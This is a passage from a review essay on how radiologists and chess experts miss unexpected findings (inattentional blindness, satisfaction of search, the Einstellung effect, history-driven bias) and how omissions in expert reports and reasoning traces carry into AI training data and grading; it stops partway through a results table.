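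Williams and colleagues then compared the radiologists who reported the breast mass with those who missed it.

| | 17 who reported the mass | 33 who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| Chest CT scans read per week | 55 | 33 |
| Lung nodules found | 59.7% | 57.7% |
| Time spent looking at the mass | 2.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Time to complete the case | 145 s | 122 s |
| Share of the image searched | 49% | 44% |

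Experience and skill at finding nodules did not predict who would miss the mass, and specialists in chest imaging did no better than other radiologists. Failing to find a difference among 50 people is weak evidence that none exists, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 3.4 times as likely if the radiologists who missed the mass and those who noticed it had equal experience as if they did not, and 3.2 times as likely if the two groups were equally good at finding nodules. Both results only just exceed 3, the minimum Williams and colleagues had set for moderate evidence. The comparisons of weekly reading, time on the case and share of the image searched were inconclusive, so radiologists who read many chest scans may still have an advantage.

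Location probably matters more. The breast mass lay outside the chest wall, while the lymph nodes lay inside it, closer to where the radiologists were looking for nodules. Those who missed the mass looked at it for an average of half a second, and the times varied so widely that most must have spent less. Unlike the gorilla, the mass probably went unnoticed by many of these radiologists because they hardly looked at it. Both groups searched less than half of the image, which is sensible when looking for nodules but makes a breast cancer easy to miss.

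The second study tested whether radiologists could see the abnormalities when they were not concentrating on nodules. Thirty other radiologists viewed the same scan and a normal one online. For each scan, they ticked their findings on a list of lung nodules, a breast mass, enlarged lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, and no major findings. Only one of the 30 missed the breast mass, and three missed the lymph nodes. Nobody reported either finding in the normal scan, so the radiologists were not ticking every box.

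The drop in misses from 66% to 3% does not isolate the effect of a broader search, because the list named the breast mass. The second group also did not have to click on dozens of nodules, and had not just read several scans in which only nodules mattered. The study shows that radiologists can easily see the mass when someone suggests it might be there, but not how many would find it if asked only to report anything abnormal. That miss rate would presumably fall between 3% and 66%, and a single scan cannot show how much it would vary from case to case.

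The list may also have encouraged false alarms. Fourteen of the 30 ticked pneumonia for the scan with the breast mass, although Williams and colleagues do not mention pneumonia when describing the scan.

### What counts as a true test

Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine, covering surgery and patient monitoring as well as radiology, and found reasons to doubt the interpretation of every one. They argue that a true test has to meet three criteria:

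- The object must be entirely unexpected. If the researchers use several objects, they must report separately how many people noticed the first one, because anyone who has noticed one surprise may start looking for others.
- People must be able to do the main task without detecting the object.
- The researchers must measure noticing directly, by asking people whether they saw the object or by recording an action that clearly shows they did.

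The ball-passing study meets all three. Each viewer saw one unexpected event, could count passes without noticing it, and answered direct questions about it. The researchers also replaced anyone who already knew of such experiments. The lung gorilla study comes close, and Hults and colleagues object only that its researchers asked three increasingly specific questions without stating which answers counted as noticing.

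The breast cancer study has two more serious problems. First, the scan contained two extra findings. Thirty-five radiologists reported the lymph nodes and only 17 reported the breast mass, so at least 18 reported the lymph nodes but not the mass. If they noticed the lymph nodes while reading the scan, they already knew that it contained more than nodules. This could have led them to search more widely, or it could have made them less likely to keep looking. Two objects also give people two chances to notice something. If half of people would notice each object on its own, about three-quarters should notice at least one.

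The second problem is that radiologists have a professional duty to report any important abnormality, whatever the scan was for. Some of them may have also been looking for other disease, in which case their attention was divided and the mass was not entirely unexpected. Williams and colleagues disagree, arguing that their results meet an older set of criteria: most observers missed the mass, it was fully visible, people identified it when asked, and they missed it more often when attending to something else. But the people who identified it when asked were the second group, whom Hults and colleagues do not count as a test because the list had told them what to look for.

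Prevention could depend on whether the radiologist missed the cancer because of divided attention or inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues cite evidence that people who score well on vigilance tests miss fewer second targets, so hospitals could in principle select radiologists for vigilance. By contrast, a meta-analysis of 38 articles found that standard cognitive tests hardly predict who will notice a truly unexpected object. If inattentional blindness caused the miss, choosing better readers will not help much, and adding a reviewer who is looking for something different would be more useful.

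Job experience may still help in some settings. Hults and colleagues report that in a simulated traffic stop, 67% of experienced police officers noticed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 42% of trainees. But when watching a video of an operation, 83% of medical students noticed the patient's head moving, compared with only 42% of anaesthesiologists. A gun is relevant to every traffic stop, whereas the anaesthesiologists were probably concentrating on the patient's heart and lungs.

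Any study that relies on a yes-or-no question may also overestimate how many people miss something, because people who are unsure what they saw may say no. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* tested this in five online experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, a red line appeared briefly and unexpectedly while people were judging the length of the arms of a cross, and 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told participants about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had said they noticed nothing, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That would be the result if roughly a quarter of them had some information about where the line was and the rest guessed.

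Later experiments included people who were shown no extra object, which gave a false alarm rate. In one experiment, 71% of people who were shown an object said they had noticed something, as did about 7% of those who were not. This gives a threshold (C) of 0.45, which means people were reluctant to say they had noticed something. Every radiologist in the first breast cancer study was shown the mass, so that study has no false alarm rate and cannot separate a failure to see the mass from reluctance to report it. But the later experiments used flashed lines, which are very different from CT scans, and a radiologist who has a faint impression of a mass but does not report it has still missed it.

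### Looking for "anything else"

In radiology, an incidental finding is an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as a tumour on a chest X-ray taken for suspected pneumonia. A review cited by both Williams and Wolfe reported incidental findings in about a quarter of images, though many turn out to be harmless.

Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, argue that missing an incidental finding differs from both inattentional blindness and satisfaction of search. In inattentional blindness, radiologists may miss a gorilla in a scan because they are not looking for one, but they know that a patient with suspected pneumonia might have a tumour and that they ought to report it. Satisfaction of search occurs only after the reader has found something else, whereas readers can miss an incidental finding even when it is the only abnormality in the image.

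To study these errors without radiologists, Wolfe and colleagues designed a task called mixed hybrid search. People memorise three specific pictures (such as a particular rabbit, truck and spoon) and three categories (such as masks, furniture and plants). They must pass a memory test to show that they know the targets, and then they search screens of 4 to 16 photographs for any of these six targets. The pictures stand for the disease the doctor suspects, and the categories stand for the vaguer "anything else" a radiologist should report.

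In three experiments with 12 people each, participants missed far more of the category targets than of the specific ones, except when the category targets were much more common.

| | Specific pictures missed | Category targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: equally common | 9% | 27% |
| Experiment 2: categories rarer (1 target in 5) | 5% | 37.5% |
| Experiment 2: equally common | 9% | 23% |
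| Experiment 2: categories more common (4 targets in 5) | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3: categories rarer, and both kinds could appear together | 3.6% | 36.6% |

Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people decide when to give up based partly on how long the easy targets take to find. They find the specific pictures quickly, so they stop before they have properly checked for furniture or plants. Rarity makes this worse, as it probably does in hospitals, where any particular incidental finding is uncommon. Part of the gap may exist simply because categories are harder to search for in general. People missed more category targets in the mixed task than when they searched for six categories alone, but this difference fell just short of the researchers' strict standard for significance.

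The third experiment tested whether satisfaction of search was responsible. When each target appeared alone, people found 96.4% of the specific pictures and 63.4% of the category targets. If finding one had no effect on finding the other, people should have found both about 61% of the time when both were present, and they did so 61.6% of the time. When two category targets appeared together, people found both 57% of the time instead of the predicted 42%, perhaps because finding the first reminded them to look for the second.

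In *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, Rubtsova and Gorbunova (2022) repeated the task with pictures of food. People again found specific items more accurately than items from a category, and their accuracy in finding category items was not significantly lower when a specific item was on the same screen. With only 14 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

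The breast cancer study does not separate the errors as clearly. Williams and colleagues doubt that their radiologists simply stopped too early, because those who missed the mass searched for about as long as those who found it. But those who missed it finished 24 seconds sooner on average, and the Bayes factor for that comparison was inconclusive. The scan also contained 11 nodules, and finding some of them might have satisfied the radiologists. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show other radiologists the same scan without the nodules, as Berbaum and his co-workers did in their chest experiments.

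### The question put to the reader

If radiologists miss things because they are looking for something else, reminding them to look more widely might help. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, tried several ways of doing this in the mixed hybrid task. They first interrupted the search every ten trials to show people a highlighted object, usually a category target, and ask whether it was a target. People missed only 2% of the highlighted targets, so they had not forgotten the categories and could identify the objects once they were pointed out. But they still missed about 30% of category targets when they had to search for them, and 26% even with only one category to remember.

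Next, the researchers asked two questions about each screen, first whether it contained any of the specific pictures and then whether it contained anything from the categories. This resembles a radiologist checking for pneumonia and then asking whether there is anything else of note. People still missed 35% of the category targets. They typically spent about two seconds on the first question and one on the second, so they seem to have done most of their searching before the second question.

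Only a full checklist helped. When people had to answer yes or no for each of the six targets by name, they missed about 18% of category targets, but each screen took about 8.5 seconds, partly because they had to click at least seven times. Nartker and colleagues point out that a list of everything that could be wrong in a chest or abdomen would be far too long to be practical.

So it matters whether a question names the target or only asks for "anything else". The second group of radiologists had a list that named the breast mass, but a real scan request would name only what the doctor already suspected, which makes their result less reassuring.

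Hospital cases also suggest that what doctors are asked to look for affects what they find. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients known to have a particular kind of lesion. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists whom the researchers had told to look for such lesions found at least one in all but 4.5 patients on average. In another case, researchers asked 12 ophthalmologists to rule out a melanoma, and 11 missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object.

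Telling radiologists which organ matters does not always have this effect. Williams and colleagues (2022) gave radiologists abdominal scans and said that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but found about as many abnormalities in the other one. Hults and colleagues criticise the study for leaving out much of the detail needed to interpret it, including how many people noticed each abnormality. The radiologists may have looked beyond the donated organ because the researchers asked for any region of concern.

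Williams and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that a patient's history helps readers find abnormalities related to it, so these experiments don't imply that radiologists should read scans without knowing why the doctor ordered them. Megan Mills, a radiologist and co-author of the breast cancer study, told the University of Utah that with a specific reason for the scan, "the haystack is much more manageable". Some clinicians told Nartker and colleagues that they look at an image without any particular question in mind before reading why the patient needed it. This might preserve the benefits of both approaches, but nobody had tested it in the mixed hybrid task.

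Adding more readers does not solve the problem if they all have the same narrow instruction. Suppose a hospital picked three of the 50 radiologists in the first breast cancer study at random and went with the majority. At least two of the three would miss the cancer about 74% of the time, compared with 66% for a single radiologist. Because they share the error, anyone who took their agreement as the correct answer would record the breast as normal.

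Developers who use expert labels to train or check an AI model face the same difficulty. Most of the scans in the breast cancer study came from a public database in which four chest radiologists had marked the lung nodules and looked at one another's anonymous marks before making their final decisions. This is a careful way to label nodules, but an unmarked breast may still be abnormal, because the radiologists were marking nodules. To interpret a missing label, a developer needs to know what the experts were asked to find.

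## What expertise hides, and what experts' accounts of their reasoning leave out

Students and lay people, like radiologists, miss things after a first find or a narrow instruction, so many of the misses in these experiments do not depend on training. But training might also cause some misses. Learning to read an X-ray largely means learning which shadows don't matter, and a radiologist who has learned to disregard a kind of shadow may also disregard it in the rare patient for whom it matters. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, warn that experts' habit of looking straight at the relevant areas saves time but "can also mask unexpected findings".

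The same learning could make experts unreliable at reporting their own reasoning, because much of what they do becomes too fast or habitual to describe. This matters to anyone who wants to train or check an AI model against the steps experts write down.

### Which films experts remember

Experience seems to make people worse in at least one task with X-rays. In *The influence of expertise on X-ray image processing*, Myles-Worsley, Johnston and Simons (1988) showed faces and chest films to people with different amounts of radiological experience, then tested which ones they recognised. Memory for abnormal films improved with experience, but memory for normal films declined, and the most experienced radiologists recognised normal films no better than chance.

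In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1992), the senior radiologists recognised 59% of the abnormal films they had seen and mistook 25% of the new ones for films they had seen, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. They remembered faces about equally well.

The senior radiologists saw each film for half a second. They apparently noticed what was wrong with a diseased chest but little that would distinguish one healthy chest from another, as one would expect of people who have learned to ignore normal variation. This is a sensible way to read X-rays, since a radiologist seldom needs to remember the exact slope of a healthy patient's ribs.

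However, the radiologists may have noticed the features of the normal films, judged them harmless and forgotten them, which is different from failing to see them. The abnormal films also had an advantage because each showed a different abnormality. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* explains that distinctive pictures are generally easier to remember because fewer similar memories compete with them. A tumour makes a film distinctive only to someone who can recognise a tumour. The paper also cites a later experiment in which radiologists remembered abnormal mammograms better than normal ones.

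A test with longer viewing times gave a less clear result. In *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*, Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016) gave 12 radiologists and 12 people without medical training three seconds to study each of 72 images, then asked them to tell 36 of these from 36 new ones. With chest X-rays, the radiologists were right 65% of the time and the others 55%. With everyday scenes, the two groups scored 85% and 81%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

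Three chest specialists who did not take the test had predicted which X-rays would be easy to remember. They tended to choose the abnormal ones, but their predictions were poor. The radiologists who took it were right on 68% of the "easy" X-rays and 61% of the "difficult" ones. If radiologists remembered abnormal X-rays much better, these predictions should have been more accurate. The advantage that Myles-Worsley and her colleagues found may therefore depend on very short viewing times, or it may be smaller than their experiment suggested.

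Testing detection would be more direct than testing memory. Waite and colleagues describe a study in which experts were more sensitive to medically important findings, such as nodules, than to unimportant ones, such as bullae (air pockets in the lung). This fits the idea that training tunes perception to what matters, but it does not show that experts detect fewer bullae than novices.

### A familiar solution that hides a better one

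In the Einstellung effect (from a German word for a mental set), a familiar solution prevents people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After five puzzles that required the same long method, more than 80% of people kept using it when a shorter one would also work. When they then got a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long method. Psychologists have also studied the effect in chess, where ratings measure a player's skill precisely.

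*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tested whether real expertise has the same effect. The researchers showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. One solution was the "smothered mate", a famous five-move sequence in which a player gives up the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces. A less familiar checkmate took three moves. Players who missed the shorter solution then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

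| | Found the three-move mate with the familiar mate available | Found it with the familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Grandmasters | 100% | not needed |
| 6 International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| 11 Masters | 18% | 100% |
| 11 Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| 8 Class A players | not tested | 63% |
| 8 Class B players | not tested | 13% |
| 8 Class C players (average) | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar mate was on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, Masters about as well as Class B players, and Candidate Masters as badly as average players. Each of these gaps in skill is about three standard deviations, enough that the weaker player would almost never beat the stronger one.

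Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed to find it searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as the seven to ten seconds spent by those who succeeded, so a lack of effort does not explain the failures. Strong players had little idea how powerful the effect was. Twelve other strong players who saw both solutions guessed that 74% of Masters would find the shorter one. One said, "No Master would miss [the shorter solution] in this position."

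Eye tracking suggests why the players failed. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a further experiment with two new groups of Candidate Masters. Nobody who saw the position with both solutions found the shorter one, while everyone who saw the other version did. The players who missed it said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. Their first idea seems to have directed their attention to whatever supported it.

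The effect also persisted after the researchers removed the smothered mate from the position. Players who had already seen the original position took an average of 78 seconds to find the shorter solution, compared with 37 seconds for players who had not.

### Does more skill make it worse?

These experiments show that experts can get stuck, but not that they get stuck more often than novices. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) compared 17 experts with 17 unrated club players. In one problem, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight people in each group chose it. In three other problems, the familiar move was a blunder, and none of the experts and only a minority of the novices chose it.

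The experts who found the best move in the first problem gradually looked away from the familiar one. Experts and novices who settled for the familiar move kept looking at it. A first idea therefore seems most likely to trap people when it is good enough that nothing obviously goes wrong. A diagnosis that accounts for most of a patient's symptoms may have the same effect on a radiologist. But the equal scores come from a single chess problem, which isn't enough to establish that experts and novices are equally vulnerable.

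Other researchers have reported that knowledge can put people at a disadvantage. Bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles designed to suggest baseball terms. Bartenders and waitresses were less accurate than other people at judging the surface of the water in a tilted glass, although a better-controlled replication found the opposite. Bilalić and his co-workers object that all these tasks lie outside the participants' expertise, which for bartenders is serving drinks rather than drawing water levels.

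Among chess players, those with more skill were more likely to avoid the trap, and all six Grandmasters did. Something similar may happen in radiology. Norman and colleagues quote an account of trainees who could not see a collapsed part of a lung because they had already mistaken it for a normal artery. Experienced radiologists were better at revising their first interpretation. A person may need some knowledge to become fixed on a wrong interpretation like this, and much more to revise it.

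### What experts gain

The clearest benefit of training is the ability to sense at a glance that something is wrong with an X-ray, and this ability extends beyond what the single-glance chest experiments showed. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looked at two-thirds of the cancers in a set of mammograms within the first second. In other studies, radiologists could recognize an image as abnormal after seeing only its healthy half, and their first impression of an image that still looked normal gave some indication of whether an abnormality would appear later.

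This skill does not extend to other kinds of pictures. Waite and colleagues report that radiologists were no better than lay people at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd. Expert chess players have a similar specialised skill. According to *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, they looked more often than intermediate players at the pieces relevant to the best move, and did so within their first five fixations (the brief pauses between eye movements).

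*Looking for cancer* questions whether the time before a reader first looks at an abnormality is, on its own, a good sign of rapid overall perception. Looking early also does not always lead to a good decision. In Sheridan and Reingold's chess problems, the tempting familiar move was a trap. Experts recognised the pattern quickly, so their eyes reached that corner of the board in 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 0.72 seconds for novices.

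Experience can also help people notice something unexpected, as it did for police officers in a simulated traffic stop. Simons and Schlosser (2017), in *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, tested 75 experienced officers and 100 trainees at a police academy in Illinois. The participants thought the stop was another training exercise. They had to approach a parked car whose driver, played by an actor, had failed to stop at a stop sign, and issue a ticket or a warning. A realistic-looking gun lay in full view on the passenger's side of the dashboard.

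The officers missed the gun less often than the trainees did. The researchers could be fairly sure who had seen it, because anyone who noticed it always drew attention to it. Whether the driver was polite or angry made little difference.

The officers may have inspected the car more efficiently, or they may have had more attention to spare because they no longer had to think about where to stand and what to say. The officers averaged 12 years on patrol, and those with more experience were hardly more likely to notice the gun (r = 0.08). This fits the second explanation, since a few years are probably enough to make a traffic stop routine. It also means that experience stopped helping when a third of officers were still missing the gun.

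Experience brought no such benefit to the radiologists who missed a breast cancer while looking for nodules, or to the anaesthesiologists who missed a gorilla in an X-ray. Overall, the evidence only weakly supports the claim that training creates blind spots that novices don't have. Within the experts' own field, only memory for normal films clearly got worse with experience, and that experiment did not measure detection. Stronger evidence shows that experts take in images selectively and that their skill often does not prevent errors when something falls outside the usual pattern.

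### When the conclusion shapes the evidence

In a written diagnosis, the radiologist usually lists the features of the image and then concludes which disease they indicate. Norman and colleagues point out that this order suggests the radiologist gathered the features first, without regard to the conclusion. They suspected that radiologists often form an opinion about the disease early and that this opinion influences which features they report.

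To find out, they chose bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways in young children. Doctors look for five features on the X-ray, including overinflated lungs and streaks near the centre of the chest. None is unique to the disease, and each can be hard to identify.

In their first experiment, three leading children's radiologists read 50 films, half of them from children with bronchiolitis. They marked each of the five features as present, absent or uncertain, and read the films again a week later. Nobody asked them for a diagnosis or told them anything about the patients.

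The radiologists often changed their minds between readings, and their changes on different features tended to go in the same direction. Each radiologist read each film twice, which gave 150 pairs of readings. In 16 pairs, the radiologist's judgements of all five features switched between "absent" and "present or uncertain". All five switched in the same direction in 14 of those 16 pairs, compared with about one expected if the judgements had been independent. The radiologists seem to have seen the film as diseased in one week and healthy in the other, and to have marked the features to match.

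The second experiment tested the cause directly. Four experts, two of whom had also taken part in the first, read the same films with a short clinical history. Each of the 26 films that were hard to interpret went to two experts with the history "fever, cough, and tachypnea" (rapid breathing) and to the other two with "preoperative screen in a well child". On the clear-cut films, the history always matched the patient, so that the experts would not become suspicious.

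| Average number of features reported, out of five | History of illness | History of a healthy child |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, ambiguous films from children with bronchiolitis | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Experts, ambiguous films from healthy children | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| Trainees, ambiguous films from children with bronchiolitis | 2.29 | 1.79 |
| Trainees, ambiguous films from healthy children | 1.54 | 0.89 |

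A few words about the patient increased the number of signs of disease the experts reported on the same film by about 25–50%, according to Norman and colleagues. The four trainees, in their first year of radiology, were influenced to about the same degree, so experience did not prevent the effect.

The experiment had only four experts and one disease, so it could not settle whether the history changed what the experts saw or only what they were willing to report. When the researchers left out the features marked "uncertain", the effect on the experts was weaker and could have been chance (p = 0.09), though it persisted with the trainees included. The analysis of whether the history improved discrimination or only moved the threshold was also inconclusive.

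Using the history in this way need not be a mistake, because in a real hospital the history is usually true. A shadow that would be normal variation in a healthy child is more likely to be a sign of disease in a feverish one, and a good radiologist takes that into account. Norman and colleagues make the same point. The problem arises when someone else reads the list of features as evidence separate from the history.

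Suppose a child has a 50% chance of having bronchiolitis, and a history of fever and cough raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The X-ray shows a faint streak that is only normal variation, but because of the history, the radiologist reports it as a sign of disease. A reviewer who treats the streak as new evidence that doubles the odds counts the history twice and arrives at 8 to 1, or 89%.

Process supervision could easily make this error. Every step in the example looks acceptable. The child does have a fever, there is a streak, streaks can indicate bronchiolitis, and the conclusion follows. The fault is in how one step influenced another, which the radiologist did not write down and may not have noticed.

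### Whole films and named features

Asking experts to judge each feature separately might produce a more honest record, but it can also make their judgments less accurate. Around 1980, Richard Swensson and his co-workers found that radiologists were better at separating subtle abnormalities from normal variation when they read films the ordinary way, looking over the whole film and reporting anything that seemed abnormal, than when they judged each feature the researchers named.

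Swensson had a theory that would explain this. As Bilalić and colleagues summarise it, experts first use their trained perception to filter the image for possible signs of disease, then examine only the places that pass the filter. In free search, radiologists never deliberately judge most harmless shadows. When asked about a particular shadow, the radiologist has to judge it deliberately, and an ordinary one may look suspicious under such close attention.

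This result is compatible with the breast cancer study, in which radiologists rarely missed the mass when a list named it, because that mass was large and Swensson's result concerned subtle abnormalities. A list can make people look in places they would otherwise neglect and still make them worse at telling faint disease from normal tissue, and both effects could occur in the same reader.

Pointing to a place does not always do harm, either. In the experiment that marked where a nodule might be, radiologists judged the marked spot well even after 200 milliseconds, with a d′ of about 1.7. But nodules are fairly simple shapes, and Bilalić and colleagues caution that the result might differ for more complex abnormalities.

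If developers collect step-by-step data from experts using a form with one line for each feature, the data would be easy to score but could record a worse way of reading than the one the experts normally use. Their expertise may lie partly in how they filter features before any are written down.

### Looking at something and not reporting it

Even a careful account can differ from where a person looked. Most of the radiologists who failed to report the gorilla had looked at it, and the chess players said they were searching for alternatives while looking mainly at the familiar solution. Both chess solutions began with the same queen move, so a player could have been thinking about alternatives while looking at some of the same squares. But the players' descriptions would not have revealed how little time they spent looking at the squares that mattered for the shorter solution.

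*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) reports an experiment that separates what attracts people's eyes from what helps them judge correctly. Deng used AI to alter part of each of 60 photographs and asked 59 online participants whether AI had changed each picture. The edits were small (about 5–10% of the picture) or large (25–40%), and plausible or implausible. In one photograph, for example, the software replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, and a bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard. Webcams recorded roughly where participants looked.

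People spent 60% of their viewing time on the large edits and 16% on the small ones, but the small edits attracted more attention relative to their area. Plausibility did not significantly affect how much people looked at an edit (p = 0.41), but an implausible object roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer and roughly halved the odds that someone would look at the edit and still call the picture genuine.

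People often looked at the edited area and still gave the wrong answer. They looked at it in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials that Deng analysed. The analysis of response times, which covers only correct answers, includes 841 trials. If those were all the correct answers, at least 540 of the 1,381 trials (about 39%) ended in a wrong answer.

They may still have seen the object. Someone who looks at a cat on a bed may see it clearly but have no reason to think that the original picture contained a dog. A toaster in the same place would make them suspect a change. The plausible edits therefore partly tested whether people could infer a change from an ordinary-looking scene, and failing to do that is different from overlooking a tumour.

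The experiment has other limits. Webcams give only a coarse estimate of where someone is looking, and it is hard not to look at an edit that fills a third of a picture. Deng's analysis left out the unaltered photographs, so it cannot show whether implausible objects helped people tell altered photographs from unaltered ones or just made them readier to answer "AI". The participants were also looking for altered pictures, not disease. The result still supports radiology researchers' distinction between search errors and errors of recognition or decision. Researchers need both a record of someone's gaze, to show what they had a chance to notice, and their answer, to show what they concluded.

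### One sentence, several histories

Suppose a radiologist writes, "Nodule in the left lung. Right lung clear." The second sentence is a typical step in a reasoning trace, and a reviewer could mark it right or wrong by checking the image. But radiologists can arrive at the same sentence in very different ways.

In the X-ray experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the right lung may have looked normal at a glance, and experts cannot say much about such impressions. The radiologists rarely claimed to have spotted the abnormality itself. If required to give reasons, they would have had to work out plausible ones afterwards. Those reasons might be medically correct and useful for teaching, but they would not describe how the radiologists reached their answers. A model trained to imitate these reasons would learn the explanation, but it would have to learn the perception that came before it from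 some other source.

Or the radiologist may have studied a small shadow in the right lung for two seconds, decided it was a blood vessel and left it out of the report. The radiologist is aware, at least for a moment, of the shadow and the reason for dismissing it, so a trace could include a note such as "round shadow near the fourth rib, probably a vessel". Reports seldom mention every such shadow, because a long list of harmless ones would obscure the findings that the patient's doctor needs. If the trace is meant for training or checking a model, the dismissed shadows are some of the most useful things it could contain, because a reviewer can disagree with a dismissal only if it is recorded.

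However, asking radiologists to talk through a search aloud can change how they search. Doing so has weakened satisfaction of search, for example. The resulting trace would describe a more deliberate reading than patients usually get. Radiologists also never become aware enough of some candidates to describe them. A long gaze may be the only sign of these candidates, which is one reason developers have begun to train models on gaze as well as on words.

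The radiologist may also never have looked at the top of the right lung. Even an honest trace would omit this, because people do not generally know where they have failed to look. The chess players believed they had searched for alternatives, and a radiologist who writes "right lung clear" may believe they checked all of it. Eye tracking can reveal the gap, although not with certainty. Experts take in a good deal through peripheral vision, as the speed of the chess players' first looks suggests, so they may have some information about an area they never looked at directly.

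If the right lung contains a second nodule, all three readings produce the same false statement, and a reviewer who has only the trace would find nothing to correct.

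## Models trained on expert gaze, reports and reasoning steps

A model trained on a report that wrongly calls the right lung clear could learn the error. Expert errors could get into a model in four ways:

- An expert leaves out a finding, and the training data record it as absent.
- A model copies where experts look, in what order, and when they stop.
- Experts write reasons that fit a diagnosis they have already reached, and a model learns those reasons as if they had led to it.
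- The people who grade a model's reasoning have the same blind spot as the experts who taught it, so they never correct it.

Researchers have measured missing findings far more thoroughly than the other three.

### What reports leave out

Hospitals hold hundreds of thousands of X-rays with written reports, so the reports are a cheap source of expert labels. Typically, a program extracts the findings mentioned in each report. Someone has to look at the images again to identify what the reports omit.

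In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues had two radiologists re-read chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection. The researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist judged it at least probable. The original reports omitted 11% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lung), 38% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and 44% of enlarged hearts.

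These figures are probably inflated because they count findings that only one radiologist saw, but they were no lower in a separate set of 500 X-rays where each label required a majority of five radiologists. The original reports for that set omitted 20 of 104 effusions (19%), 80 of 153 cases of atelectasis (52%) and 102 of 151 enlarged hearts (68%).

Many of these omissions may not be perceptual errors. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute them to the way radiologists work. For example, a radiologist checking the position of a tube in an intensive care patient may see an enlarged heart but not mention it. A model given only the image and the report cannot distinguish an enlarged heart the radiologist overlooked from one the radiologist thought too minor to mention.

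Reports of knee scans have similar gaps. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) compared the reports of 58 knee MRI scans with labels that two specialists and an adjudicator had set for 12 findings. Its counts add up to 240 findings that the specialists marked as present. The reports described 166 of them (69%), recorded 44 as absent and did not mention the other 30. They described 23 of 24 anterior cruciate ligament tears but only 18 of 35 cases of excess joint fluid, and recorded 13 of the others as absent.

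Some of these disagreements are probably about how much fluid counts as abnormal. An AI model extracted the findings from the reports and may have misread a few. Either way, a model trained on these reports would get nearly complete information about torn ligaments and poor information about fluid.

### When silence becomes "normal"

An omission does more harm if it becomes a statement in the training data that nothing is there. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach a model to reason aloud like a radiologist. Radiologists had recorded their thoughts on only 100 X-rays, so the researchers had a language model rewrite about 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style. They told it to go through the chest region by region and comment on both the presence and absence of abnormalities.

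In the paper's example, the original report describes a chest tube, a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a small effusion and an enlarged heart, but does not mention the bones. The rewritten version adds that the collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs look normal, with no fractures. The language model produced this from the report's text, without access to the X-ray. If the patient had a broken rib that the radiologist missed, the training data would contain a step in which an apparent expert inspects the ribs and finds nothing wrong.

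Treating unmentioned findings as absent also changes how AI systems judge reports. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to complete a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A second model then used the checklist, without the image, to judge a sentence from a report. During training, the researchers' software marked as absent any finding that the checklist left out.

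To see how much this mattered, they had eight models judge sentences against the checklists with the blanks left in. The models differed widely on whether to accept a denial such as "no pleural effusion" when the checklist did not mention effusion. Of such denials that were correct according to the labels, one model accepted 1% and another 97%. With the blanks filled in as absent, seven of the eight models accepted at least 97% of the correct denials, but they also accepted 90% or more of the false ones. The labels came from reports, so even a denial counted as correct could be wrong if a radiologist had missed the finding.

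### What a model learns from incomplete reports

A model trained on reports with omissions does not necessarily repeat them. It may learn what an enlarged heart looks like from thousands of other images whose reports do mention one. To measure the effect of the omissions, researchers need to compare models that differ only in how complete their training reports were.

Kobayashi and colleagues came closest to doing this. They took X-rays with clear positive or negative labels and deleted the finding from a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports. They then trained MedGemma, a medical model, on pairs of reports, one with the finding and one without, rewarding it for preferring the version that matched the label. They tested each model on 5,000 new images per finding.

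| Mentions deleted | Enlarged heart: hits | Enlarged heart: false alarms | Effusion: hits | Effusion: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
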